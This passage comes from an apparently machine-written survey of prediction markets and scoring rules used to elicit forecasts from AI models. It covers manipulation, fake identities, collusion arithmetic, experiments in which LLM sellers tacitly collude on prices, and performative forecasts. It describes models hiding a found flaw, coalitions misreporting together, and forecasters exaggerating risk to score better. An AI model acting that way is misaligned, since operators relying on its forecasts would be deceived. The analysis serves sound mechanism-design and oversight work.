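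Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator that wants the price to be close to a target. The other traders know that it exists but are unsure of its target. They can allow for the average target, so only the unpredictable part of the manipulation affects the price, and it acts as additional noise.

In the simplest version of Kyle's model, doubling the noise makes the informed trader trade twice as much. The price is as accurate as before, and the informed trader's profit doubles. If higher profits lead traders to gather more information, the price becomes more accurate.

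*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that the possibility of manipulation improves accuracy on average, across everything that manipulators might want and everything that traders might know. A particular purchase by a manipulator still raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. The post adds that the theory depends on its assumptions, so it is not an absolute guarantee.

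The 2004 version of Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* assumes that traders are risk-neutral, have enough money to correct the price, and can obtain more information by making an effort. AI models with small budgets may not have enough money to correct the price. If every model has already read the same documents and cannot search for others, a higher profit doesn't produce new evidence.

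Traders must also know that manipulation is possible. In the earlier example, a release is secure only if three components are sound, and one model inspects each component. Suppose the first model finds a flaw but raises the price from 12.5% to 25%, as if its component were sound. If the other two models find their components sound and trust the price, they will raise it to 50% and then towards 100%. The manipulator loses only 15.4, while the second model loses 40.5 and the third could lose its whole budget. A market that rewards models for learning from each other's trades is easy to manipulate if the models assume that every trade is honest.

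### Laboratory tests

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in an experiment published in 2006, which Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Participants traded an asset with three possible values. Half knew one of the two false values and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. Some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. Macey and Enriques note that in such experiments, informed traders often earn more when a manipulator takes part.

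In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid manipulators more when more outside observers made the prediction the manipulators wanted. These observers could see the prices but couldn't trade. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed this cost. Eight traders bet on which of two events had occurred, and each had a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. In 16 of 20 three-minute periods, they were joined by a manipulator who knew the true event and had a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's payment depended only on how much outside forecasters invested in the wrong event.

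The manipulators succeeded. In the session with them, the average price had a correlation of 0.02 with the ideal price, which reflects all the traders' signals. The correlation was 0.69 in a session without manipulators and 0.59 in another without them where traders had 50% more money. The investments of forecasters with no experience of such markets had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they would have done better by ignoring the market.

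The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods they took part in. Losses cannot discourage manipulators who make money. They may have profited because they knew the true event, but a model that finds a flaw and hides it has the same advantage.

This experiment was designed to favour manipulation. Each condition had only one session, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the cost of losses.

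The balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still helped to predict the event despite the manipulation. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers. An LMSR market has no list of waiting offers, so its operator could instead ask each model for a probability before it trades and investigate when the price is far from the average answer.

In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders expecting manipulation, but the same expectation can make the people who read the price ignore useful information.

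### Tests in real markets

On 15 October 2004, a single trader drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports from 54% to 10% in three minutes. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) found that the price no longer differed detectably from its earlier level three minutes after the attack ended. A 13-point fall in September took about 45 minutes to fade. The October attack may still have been worthwhile for the trader, because it involved about $20,000 and received coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

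The same paper reports an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. One of the researchers made 11 planned trades, totalling $3,116, and chose which party's contracts to buy at random. The trades initially moved prices by about 4% of their value. Half the effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers often accused them of distorting the odds. Price movements around these accusations were mostly short-lived. But when the analysis included state and city elections, prices were still higher five days after an alleged attempt to favour a Democrat. Historical records can't show what the prices would have been without the alleged manipulation.

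Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem with a much larger randomized experiment. In 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, they raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or did nothing. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

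Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, 33% of the effect had disappeared in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the effect had disappeared, compared with 23% in the rest, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars had similar results. Moving a price in these markets by 4 points cost $15.72 on average.

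Rasooly and Rozzi explain the lasting effect with a model of cautious traders. In their main simulation, 11 traders with widely spread beliefs trade after someone pushes the price from 50% to 55%. Their trades reverse only about 40% of that increase, because each trader limits its risk and the manipulator's bet stays in the market. The price recovers more fully when the traders agree with each other, and it does not recover if they adopt the market price as their own belief.

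These findings are compatible with the election studies. A sudden fall of 44 points in a busy market is suspicious, and traders can compare the price with polls. A 5-point change on an obscure question looks plausible, and correcting it earns little. The eleven trades in Iowa were also too few to reveal a small lasting effect.

A market of three or ten AI models has even fewer traders than the average Manifold market, which had 27 at the time of the experiment. But an operator can make every model look at every price, so distortions need not persist because traders fail to notice them. The operator can also have each model form its own estimate before seeing the price, which should have a similar effect to an outside forecast. Galanis found that changing the opening price in AI markets had no effect on accuracy on average, but a manipulator's trade, unlike an opening price, suggests to the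 other traders that someone knows something.

### Multiple identities

A manipulator can also pretend to be several participants. Suppose nine honest models report 50%, and a manipulator registers ten identities that all report 100%. The mean rises to 76% and the median to 100%.

The LMSR and the weighted-score wagering mechanism give no advantage to a participant that splits a fixed budget among several identities, but a participant can gain influence if each new identity receives its own budget. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a participant with a budget of 20 can raise the price from 50% to 59%. If the operator gives every new identity its own 20, a participant with ten identities can raise the price to 93%.

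Fresh budgets also remove the penalty for losing. A manipulator that goes bankrupt can return under another name and damage every question in a series, as in the linear pool. Separate budgets for each subject cause a milder version of this problem, because a model that has lost its budget in one subject can start again in the next. So does any rule that regularly returns money to losing models to help them recover.

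The operator therefore has to control who can join. It could give one budget to each company or each underlying model, or start newcomers with a very small budget that grows only if they forecast well. The second method delays the influence of a good new model, and it doesn't stop a model from forecasting honestly on routine questions until its budget has grown from 20 to 100, then betting it all to distort the price on one question. With b = 100, that bet could raise the price from 50% to 82%.

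### What a loss means to a model

A spending limit restrains a manipulator whatever its motives, but the risk of losing points deters a model only if it has a reason to avoid the loss. Points don't matter to a language model by themselves, but they can affect its behaviour if its developer uses them as a reward in training, or if the model is trying to keep its influence over later questions. An instruction to maximize profit may also work, but only as long as the model follows it.

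If losses don't change how a manipulator behaves, a budget limits it only by reducing its later bets. The adversaries in Begin and colleagues' markets were instructed to bet against the truth, so losses could limit their influence without changing their aim. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, losses could not make the language models forecast more honestly, because only their stake networks learned from payoffs.

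Even a model that cares about its budget may care more about the final price. Suppose the correct price is 50%, b is 100, and the model values each percentage point increase in the final price at 0.4. If nobody corrects the price, raising it by one point gains the model 0.4 at an expected cost of 0.02. Raising it by ten points gains 4 at an expected cost of 2, and going much further isn't worthwhile.

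For small distortions, the expected cost grows with the square of the distortion, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. Any outside interest, however weak, therefore makes some distortion worthwhile if nobody will correct it. Doubling b roughly halves the most profitable distortion, but it also doubles the operator's largest possible subsidy.

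## Collusion among participants

The honesty guarantees for scoring rules and wagering mechanisms cover only a participant that acts alone. Participants that coordinate can often earn more by misreporting together. Suppose an operator pays each of the three models from the opening case 1 minus its Brier penalty. Their probabilities are 40%, 50% and 90%, and they agree to all report the mean, 60%.

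| Reports | Total payment if there is a flaw | Total payment if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

The group gains 0.14 whatever the outcome, which is the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their mean. The models have to pool their payments because the 40% model, by its own belief, expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 60%. If each model receives what its honest forecast would have earned plus a third of the 0.14, all three are better off.

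Collusion makes the operator pay more for less information. The linear pool is still 60%, but the median rises from 50% to 60%, and three models that disagree sharply appear to agree. Because all three get the same score, the operator also can't tell which of them forecasts best.

### Which payment rules coalitions can exploit

Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question allows this kind of arbitrage whenever the members of a coalition disagree. The argument has two steps:

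- The difference between what a rule pays for "yes" and what it pays for "no" grows with the reported probability. A coalition can therefore find a common report q that leaves the sum of its members' differences unchanged. Switching to q then changes the coalition's total payment by the same amount in both outcomes.
- Someone who believed q would expect the report q to score higher than any other, because the rule is strictly proper. That person would expect the switch to raise the total. Since the change is the same in both outcomes, it is a gain in both.

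q is the mean of the beliefs under the Brier score and their logarithmic pool under the log score. For the three models, the logarithmic pool is 64.5% and gains them 0.40. For the most common scoring rules, Chun and Shachter extend the result to questions with more than two outcomes. The gain grows quickly with disagreement. Under the Brier score, two models with beliefs of 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two with beliefs of 40% and 60%.

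Members of a coalition may not know they are in one. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster what they would have earned had it passed their forecast on, and submits the same report for everyone. The portal makes a guaranteed profit, and running it requires no knowledge of the question. A company that relays several AI models' forecasts to an operator could do the same.

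In a self-financing scheme, such as the weighted-score wagering mechanism, the coalition's gain comes from the other participants. Suppose the 40% and 90% models stake 40 and 80 and both report their stake-weighted mean, 73.3%, while the 50% model stakes 40 and reports honestly. Compared with honest reporting, the coalition gains 1.67 in either outcome, and the 50% model loses the same amount. The 50% model's expected payoff falls from 3.3 to 1.6, which gives it less reason to take part. A coalition of all three would gain nothing, because there would be no other participants to gain from. With many similar participants, the most profitable coalition holds half of the stakes.

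A mechanism that prevents arbitrage by one participant may still allow it by a coalition. In Chen and colleagues' modified wagering mechanism, the operator keeps 2.8 when the three models report honestly. If all three report the same probability, the operator keeps nothing, so together they gain that 2.8.

### Contracts that rule out certain gains

With two participants, the operator can pay each the difference between its own score and the other's. The payments always sum to zero, so the pair can't gain by colluding. With three or more, the operator also has to stop every smaller coalition from gaining at the others' expense. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, by Neyman and Roughgarden, solves this problem.

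Let a model's error e_i be the distance between its report and the outcome, so that a report of 90% has an error of 0.1 if there is a flaw and 0.9 if there is none. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version of their contract pays model i, up to a constant factor,

(sum of the others' errors)² − e_i².

A model's own report affects only the last term, which is its Brier penalty, so honesty is still optimal for a model that acts alone. If T is the sum of everyone's errors, the payment equals

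(T − e_i)² − e_i² = T(T − 2e_i).

A coalition of k models with a total error of E therefore receives T(kT − 2E). If the other models' reports stay the same, this amount depends only on E and increases with it. But the coalition cannot gain in both outcomes, because any change in a report that raises E in one outcome lowers it by the same amount in the other. In the opening case, the three models receive 1.44 in total if there is a flaw and 3.24 if there is none, and switching to 60% changes neither figure.

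The one remaining exception is when everyone outside a two-member coalition gives some outcome a probability of 0%, because the pair can then gain in that outcome without losing in any other. The full contract removes this exception by adding a term based on the probability that the other participants gave to the actual outcome.

The contract is expensive. With ten models, the simplest version can pay out as much as 800 in total, compared with at most 10 when each model receives 1 minus its Brier penalty. Dividing all payments by 80 also divides the reward for honesty by 80. A model's earnings are a poor measure of its skill because most of its payment depends on the other models' errors. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier mechanism that works only if reports stay a fixed distance from 0% and 100%.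 Its payments can also be scaled down, but according to Neyman this leaves almost no reward over most of the permitted range.

### Gains that are likely but not certain

Because a coalition's payment rises with its total error, models that agree can profit by lying together. Suppose all three models believe a flaw is 90% likely. If they report this honestly, they expect a total payment of 0.81. If they all report 0%, they expect 8.1. Lying would cost them 7.29 if there were no flaw, so this isn't arbitrage, but they think there is only a 10% chance of that.

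Neyman gives similar examples of what he calls expected arbitrage, in which every member expects the coalition's total payment to be at least as high as before and at least one expects it to be higher. He proves that the members can then divide the payments so that none expects to lose. He leaves open whether any strictly proper rule excludes expected arbitrage.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes two random mechanisms to address collusion. In the first, after collecting the reports, the operator pairs participants at random and pays each the difference between its score and its partner's. In the second, the operator arranges participants in a random ring and compares each with the one before it. Honesty is optimal for a participant acting alone, and the group as a whole cannot gain because the payments sum to zero.

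But the proof for pairs covers only coalitions of two models that the draw has matched with each other. Suppose four models take part, and two of them, with beliefs of 40% and 90%, agree to report 65%. One time in three, the draw matches them with each other, and their total payment is zero whatever they report. Otherwise each faces an outsider, and together they receive 0.125 more than if they had reported their beliefs, whether or not there is a flaw. On average, the random draw gives the same payments as a self-financing scheme in which each participant competes with all the others, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that coalitions can exploit such a scheme. The ring gives the same average payments. Neyman's question therefore remains open.

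None of these contracts stops an outsider from paying participants to lie. Under the Brier score, a model that assigns an event a 90% probability loses 0.16 on average by reporting 50%, so it gains from any larger bribe. A coalition that wants a particular decision, such as approval of a release, may accept the same loss without a bribe.

### Coalitions in a sequential market

A coalition has less to gain from false agreement in an LMSR market. If its members trade one after another, their combined profit depends only on the price before their first trade and the price after their last, because the intermediate prices cancel out. Chun and Shachter show that arbitrage is possible if an outsider trades before each member and ignores the members' reports. Each member then earns its own score minus a score that the coalition can't affect. Chun and Shachter describe these conditions as rather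 strong, and outsiders who learn from the price don't meet them.

Hiding information also leaves a profit for someone else. Suppose every member of a coalition believes that the probability of a flaw is 90% but leaves the price at 50%. With b = 100, they give up an expected profit of 36.8, which an outsider with the same evidence can collect by moving the price to 90%. To keep the price at 50%, the coalition must therefore include everyone who has the evidence and enough money to act on it, but it can leave out people who haven't seen the evidence, since they won't correct the price.

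If there are no outsiders, the result depends on the coalition's goal. A coalition that seeks only profit earns the most by moving the price to its members' combined belief. The operator gets a good forecast but can't tell which members deserve credit for it, since they can decide among themselves who makes which trade. A coalition that seeks to hide the flaw can leave the price alone. It gives up the market maker's subsidy, but its members' budgets don't shrink, so they can do the same on the next question. In a market of Kelly bettors without a subsidy, hiding the flaw costs the group no profit, because the members could only have won money from each other.

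### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Participants can also learn to act as a coalition without an agreement. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports this in simulated financial markets. In each period, two trading programs received the true value of a new asset, along with the previous asset's price and value, but not each other's orders. Each program then chose among 15 order sizes using Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each action is in each situation and mostly repeats the best one. Other traders placed random orders or ignored news about the asset, and a market maker set the price from past data.

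Informed traders in such a market profit when the price is wrong, so together they earn more if they trade cautiously. By the formulas in Dou and colleagues' model, two competing traders move the price on average two-thirds of the way from its normal level to the asset's true value, and ten move it 91% of the way. A cartel of either size moves it only halfway.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and continued each one until the programs' strategies had not changed for a million periods. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues identify two causes:

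- When there was little random trading and many traders ignored news, the price revealed whether the programs had held back. They traded cautiously until the price reacted strongly to the asset's value, then traded aggressively for a while before returning to caution. This works like a punishment for breaking an agreement.
- When there was a lot of random trading, large orders sometimes caused heavy losses by bad luck. A program then stopped placing such orders and never found out that they were profitable on average. It corrected the opposite mistake, because it kept repeating orders that had been profitable by luck.

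In both cases, more collusion made prices less informative. Adding informed traders reduced collusion. Adding random trades weakened the first mechanism but strengthened the second, so random trades are not a reliable defense.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement. Whether there was an agreement matters legally, but an operator who relies on the price gets the same inaccurate forecast with or without one.

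The result may not carry over to an LMSR market where all traders are informed. In the simulations, the programs profited at the expense of other traders, and a less accurate price increased that profit. Informed traders in an LMSR market profit from the operator's subsidy, and their combined profit is highest when the final price matches what they know. Holding back could still be profitable if uninformed traders kept pushing the price away from the correct value.

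### Language models that set prices

Several experiments have tested whether language models collude as sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, put two GPT-4 sellers in a simulated market for 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. They could not communicate, but they saw past prices and kept short notes. They soon set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far above that level the prices were. The models' notes suggest they were trying to avoid a price war.

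*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended this design to four sellers and compared copies of one model with mixtures of different models. The models were the cheapest versions from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If three sellers charged the monopoly price, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50, so each seller had a strong reason to undercut the others.

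The table shows the sellers' profit above the competitive level, as a share of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. Prices count as stable if they changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Share of monopoly gain | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 14 of 20 |
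| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The negative result for GPT-5 nano does not mean that its copies competed. Their average price was 2.62, so high that they lost customers.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Collusion averaged 31% across all mixed markets and 40% in markets made up of copies of one model, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The market with one of each model came closest to competition, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. But after correction for the number of comparisons, that result is statistically significant under only some tests.

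*Institutional AI*, also from 2026, tested pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. As Lee reports, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies. *Institutional AI* also found that an outside system that enforced rules reduced collusion, but a prompt prohibiting it did not.

These experiments do not measure whether models would learn to misreport probabilities. A seller can punish a rival by cutting its own price. If an operator scores each forecast separately, no model can affect another's payment, so the models cannot punish one that returns to honest reporting. The 40% model in the opening case would also gain nothing by reporting 60% unless it received a transfer from the others. Tacit collusion therefore seems less likely in separately scored forecasts than in pricing, unless one company owns all the models. Wagering mechanisms and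 markets are closer to the pricing games because each participant's earnings depend on what the others do.

### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model can coordinate without communicating or learning, because they respond to the same situation in the same way. This can keep them at a price that benefits none of them. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, which left each seller with less than half of its competitive profit. In their notes, the copies described this as a stable cooperative arrangement.

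Copies of a model can make the same mistakes, and because they act alike, they can also mislead together. The proofs that honest reporting is a participant's best strategy hold the other participants' reports fixed, but a copy may expect the others to make the same choice it does. The table shows what three copies would expect to earn on average if they all believed the probability was 90% and always made the same choice as each other.

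| Payment rule | All report 90% | All report 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the Brier penalty | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Weighted-score wagering or random pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrage-free contract, simplest version | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| LMSR opening at 50%, b = 100 | 12.3 | 0 |

Separate Brier payments and the LMSR reward the copies for being accurate as a group. Wagering makes them indifferent to their accuracy as a group, so even a weak outside motive could determine what they report. The arbitrage-free contract rewards them for hiding what they know. Edwards notes that participants with identical beliefs lose nothing by misreporting together under his mechanisms, but argues that this arrangement is unstable because any one of them could gain by reporting truthfully. His argument is weaker for copies, since if one switches to truthful reporting, the others may do the same. An operator who uses many copies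 should therefore base at least part of the payment on accuracy itself, not only on accuracy relative to the other copies.

### Possible defenses

Models from different developers are less likely to respond in exactly the same way, but the pricing experiments suggest that two developers are not enough to prevent collusion. Using one model from each of several developers looks more promising than using several copies from each. The choice of models also matters, since adding Gemini sellers to DeepSeek sellers in Lee's markets raised the sellers' share of the monopoly gain from 24% to 73%.

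Outside traders help if they have their own evidence, enough money to move the price, and no reason to join the coalition. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations that suggests even one independent competitor is valuable. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Anonymity prevents participants from rewarding or punishing particular partners. An operator can also keep reports secret until everyone has submitted one. But the trading programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations colluded without seeing each other's orders, and copies of a model that act alike don't need to identify each other. The operator should still know who made each report, because otherwise anonymity would make collusion harder to detect.

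An operator could also test for collusion by questioning each model alone and with different partners, and checking whether its forecast changes when the evidence has not. Sudden agreement among the models is suspicious, although they may also agree because the evidence is clear. Questions whose answers the operator already knows can reveal a group of models that are all withholding the same fact.

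Examining each participant's profits separately can lead an operator to suspect the wrong one. In the markets that mixed Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept prices high while DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. In a forecasting market, one member of a coalition could lose money on a misleading trade while another profits from it, so the operator should add up profits across participants who might be working together. The models' written reasoning can also mislead. Words related to collusion appeared in 21% to 34% of the notes from the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, but in 0.1% of those from GPT-5 nano, whose copies charged the highest prices.

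## Predictions that influence their own outcome: several consistent prices

Predicting whether a software release has a flaw doesn't change whether it has one, but predicting a bank run can help cause it. If a newspaper predicts a run, more depositors may withdraw their money. Researchers call such predictions performative. The event then has no single probability, because its probability depends on which forecast is published.

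Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the bank run as an example. Let p be the published probability of a run, and let f(p) be the actual probability once depositors have read the forecast. They assume that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes 50%, the probability becomes 47.6%, so the forecast is slightly wrong. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. This happens when one of the three brackets is zero, so the newspaper could publish 10%, 60% or 90% and be right.

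### Stable and unstable fixed points

Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, works out the probability that results from the depositors' reaction, publishes that number as its new forecast, and repeats the process.

| First forecast | After 1 correction | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 31.7% | 11.6% | 10% |
| 59% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 51.9% | 10% |
| 61% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 67.0% | 90% |
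| 70% | 71.8% | 80.3% | 88.0% | 90% |

Any start below 60% leads to 10%, and any start above 60% leads to 90%. The slope of f explains why. At the fixed point 0.1, the slope is

f′(0.1) = 1 − 1.5(0.1 − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4,

so a forecast that is one point too high is only 0.4 points too high after the next correction. The slope at 0.9 is 0.64, and errors shrink there too. At 0.6 it is 1.225, so every correction makes the error larger. A fixed point is stable under this procedure if the slope there is between −1 and 1.

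By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous f has at least one fixed point. If its slope stays between −1 and 1 everywhere, with some margin, it has exactly one. Some forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a prediction of heavy traffic persuades drivers to stay at home. In that case f has only one fixed point, but if drivers react too strongly, repeated corrections to the forecast overshoot it and never settle.

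### What a single forecaster gains by reporting

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. When it does, the expected Brier penalty for publishing p is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally the forecaster can change only the first. Here it can also lower the second by making the event more predictable. A small departure from a fixed point hardly changes the first term, which is squared, but changes the second in proportion to the size of the departure. Some small departure therefore improves the forecaster's expected score, unless the slope is zero or the fixed point is at 50%.

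In the bank example, the expected penalty is 0.09 for publishing 10% or 90% and 0.24 for publishing 60%. The lowest expected penalty, 0.054, comes from publishing 100%, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6%. The forecaster therefore scores best by exaggerating the danger and helping to cause the run. Under the log score, its best report is about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%.

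This problem can arise even when there is only one fixed point and the forecast has little influence. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3), so that the only fixed point is 30%. Under the Brier score, the best report is 23.3%, which makes the actual probability 28.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case of this kind. They also show that for f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome 0%.

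The size of the error follows from setting the derivative of the penalty to zero. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

f(p) − p = f′(p) × (0.5 − p).

The error is the slope times the distance from 50%, so it can't exceed half the slope. For linear functions with slopes up to 0.5, the worst cases reach this limit, so errors can be as large as 25 percentage points. Under the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope.

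Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using random linear functions and the Brier score. In 948 completed runs, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the actual distribution (median 0.076) and 0.15 away from the fixed point. A distance of 0.10 corresponds to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. These are toy cases, but they suggest that the errors are large enough to matter.

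Even a forecaster that could publish only fixed points would have an incentive to choose extreme ones, because honest forecasts score better when events are more predictable. On a yes-or-no question, either the lowest or the highest fixed point always has the best expected score. In the bank example, 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, although depositors would prefer one to the other.

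### A cure for two outcomes but not for three

A different scoring rule can make the error on a yes-or-no question as small as the operator likes. Let g(p) be the difference between what the rule pays for a report of p if the answer is yes and what it pays if the answer is no. The best report then satisfies

f(p) − p = −f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier score, g(p) = 2p − 1, which gives the earlier formula. If the operator chooses g(p) = e^(Kp) instead, the ratio g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, and the error is the slope divided by K. With a slope of 0.5, K = 50 keeps the error to one percentage point.

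This rule's incentive for accuracy is very uneven. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. A model trained on this rule might learn little about events with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect.

The rule also always gives a higher score for yes than for no, so the forecaster scores best at the highest fixed point, where a bank run is probable. Under the mirror-image rule, g(p) = −e^(−Kp), it scores best at the lowest. An operator could use this second rule to steer the forecaster towards 10%, but would first have to decide which outcome is better.

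With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. When the forecaster's influence is small, the worst-case error an operator must accept grows at least in proportion to that influence.

Whether an AI model exploits its influence depends on how it learns. If training adjusts each forecast to match the outcomes while treating those outcomes as given, the model moves towards a stable fixed point, much as the newspaper did. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model might still come to exploit its influence. It might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, developers might keep whichever models score best, or a model trained only on past events might infer after deployment that its forecasts now affect outcomes.

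### Many small traders

Dividing the influence among many participants also reduces the error. In the market model of Oesterheld and colleagues, every trader submits a probability and receives a proper score for it. The price is the average of these reports, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and people react to the price. A trader with share w has only w times the influence of a lone forecaster. Under the Brier score, its best report satisfies

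f(price) − report = w × f′(price) × (0.5 − report).

When every share is small, every report is close to the actual probability, and so is the average report. The equilibrium price is therefore close to a fixed point. The table applies this to the bank, with traders of equal size.

| Traders | Low price | Probability of a run at that price | High price | Probability of a run at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
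| 1 | 3.1% | 8.2% | 100% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 9.3% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 9.7% | 9.9% | 90.7% | 90.4% |

A single trader would choose the high price, because the low one is the best report only among nearby prices. With ten or more traders, both prices are equilibria, and there is another equilibrium near 60%.

The model assumes that traders know f and choose their reports separately. Ten copies of one AI model that always make the same choice affect the price like one large trader, so the first row may describe them better than the second. If a few traders are large, the small traders' reports are more accurate than the price. In an LMSR market, the last trader may be able to set the price alone, whatever its share of the capital.

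When traders are small, the price matches the probability of a run, but it doesn't necessarily settle at the better fixed point. At a price of 90%, a run is 90% likely, so nobody can expect to profit by selling. A price of 10% is just as consistent, but the payments don't favour it. Every trader might prefer the bank to survive, but none can move the price to 10% alone.

### How a brief push can change the outcome

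A manipulator who distorts a price normally expects to lose money to the traders who correct it. That changes when people act on the distorted price. Suppose an LMSR market with b = 100 stands at 10%, and a manipulator buys until the price reaches 65%, risking 94. If depositors ignored the price, the probability of a run would stay at 10% and the manipulator would expect to lose 66.

If depositors do respond to the price, the probability of a run rises to 66%. Traders who estimate it correctly then have no reason to sell at 65%. As depositors and traders keep responding to each other, the price climbs to 90%, even if the manipulator does nothing more. At that probability, the manipulator expects a profit of 159 on the original purchase.

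A push to 59% would have faded. The attack works only if the price is above 60% when depositors see it, so other traders can defeat it by correcting the price first. An operator can help them by delaying publication or by publishing an average over several days. These measures protect less when the price is already close to 60%, because a small push is then enough.

### Ways to choose a fixed point

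The simplest method is to choose the starting price. If traders adjust gradually to the depositors' reactions, a bank market that opens at 50% settles at 10%, and one that opens at 65% settles at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that letting the starting point determine the result may be safer, because the forecaster then doesn't choose a fixed point to serve its own goals. But an apparently neutral starting price can still determine what happens to the bank, and the operator may not know which starting prices lead to which outcome.

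Averaging over many starting prices avoids relying on any single one. If every start from 0% to 100% is equally likely, 60% of starts lead to a forecast of 10% and 40% lead to a forecast of 90%, so the average forecast is 42%. This average describes the operator's uncertainty before it runs the procedure once from a random start, but it is not a good forecast to publish, because publishing 42% makes the probability 38%. The operator could instead publish 10% with probability 0.6 and 90% with probability 0.4. Either forecast would be correct, but a random draw would decide whether the bank is likely to survive.

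The operator could instead let the people affected choose, after showing them all the fixed points and what each would mean for them. Depositors would presumably choose 10%. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, but it requires a good estimate of f, including how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. People may also disagree, since an investor who has bet against the bank gains from a run. The operator then needs a fair way to decide whose preferences count, which a forecasting method can't provide.

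The operator could also withhold the forecast from anyone who might act on it. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on this problem in AI systems that only answer questions has the system predict a world that its answer can't influence. The operator has to keep some of these forecasts secret to check them against events, and it should pay only for the secret ones. A secret forecast can still help a regulator prepare, as long as the preparations don't affect the outcome. But publishing the forecast makes it inaccurate. If a run has a 70% probability without any forecast, publishing that figure raises the probability to 71.8% and may start the climb to 90%.

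### Forecasts for each possible action

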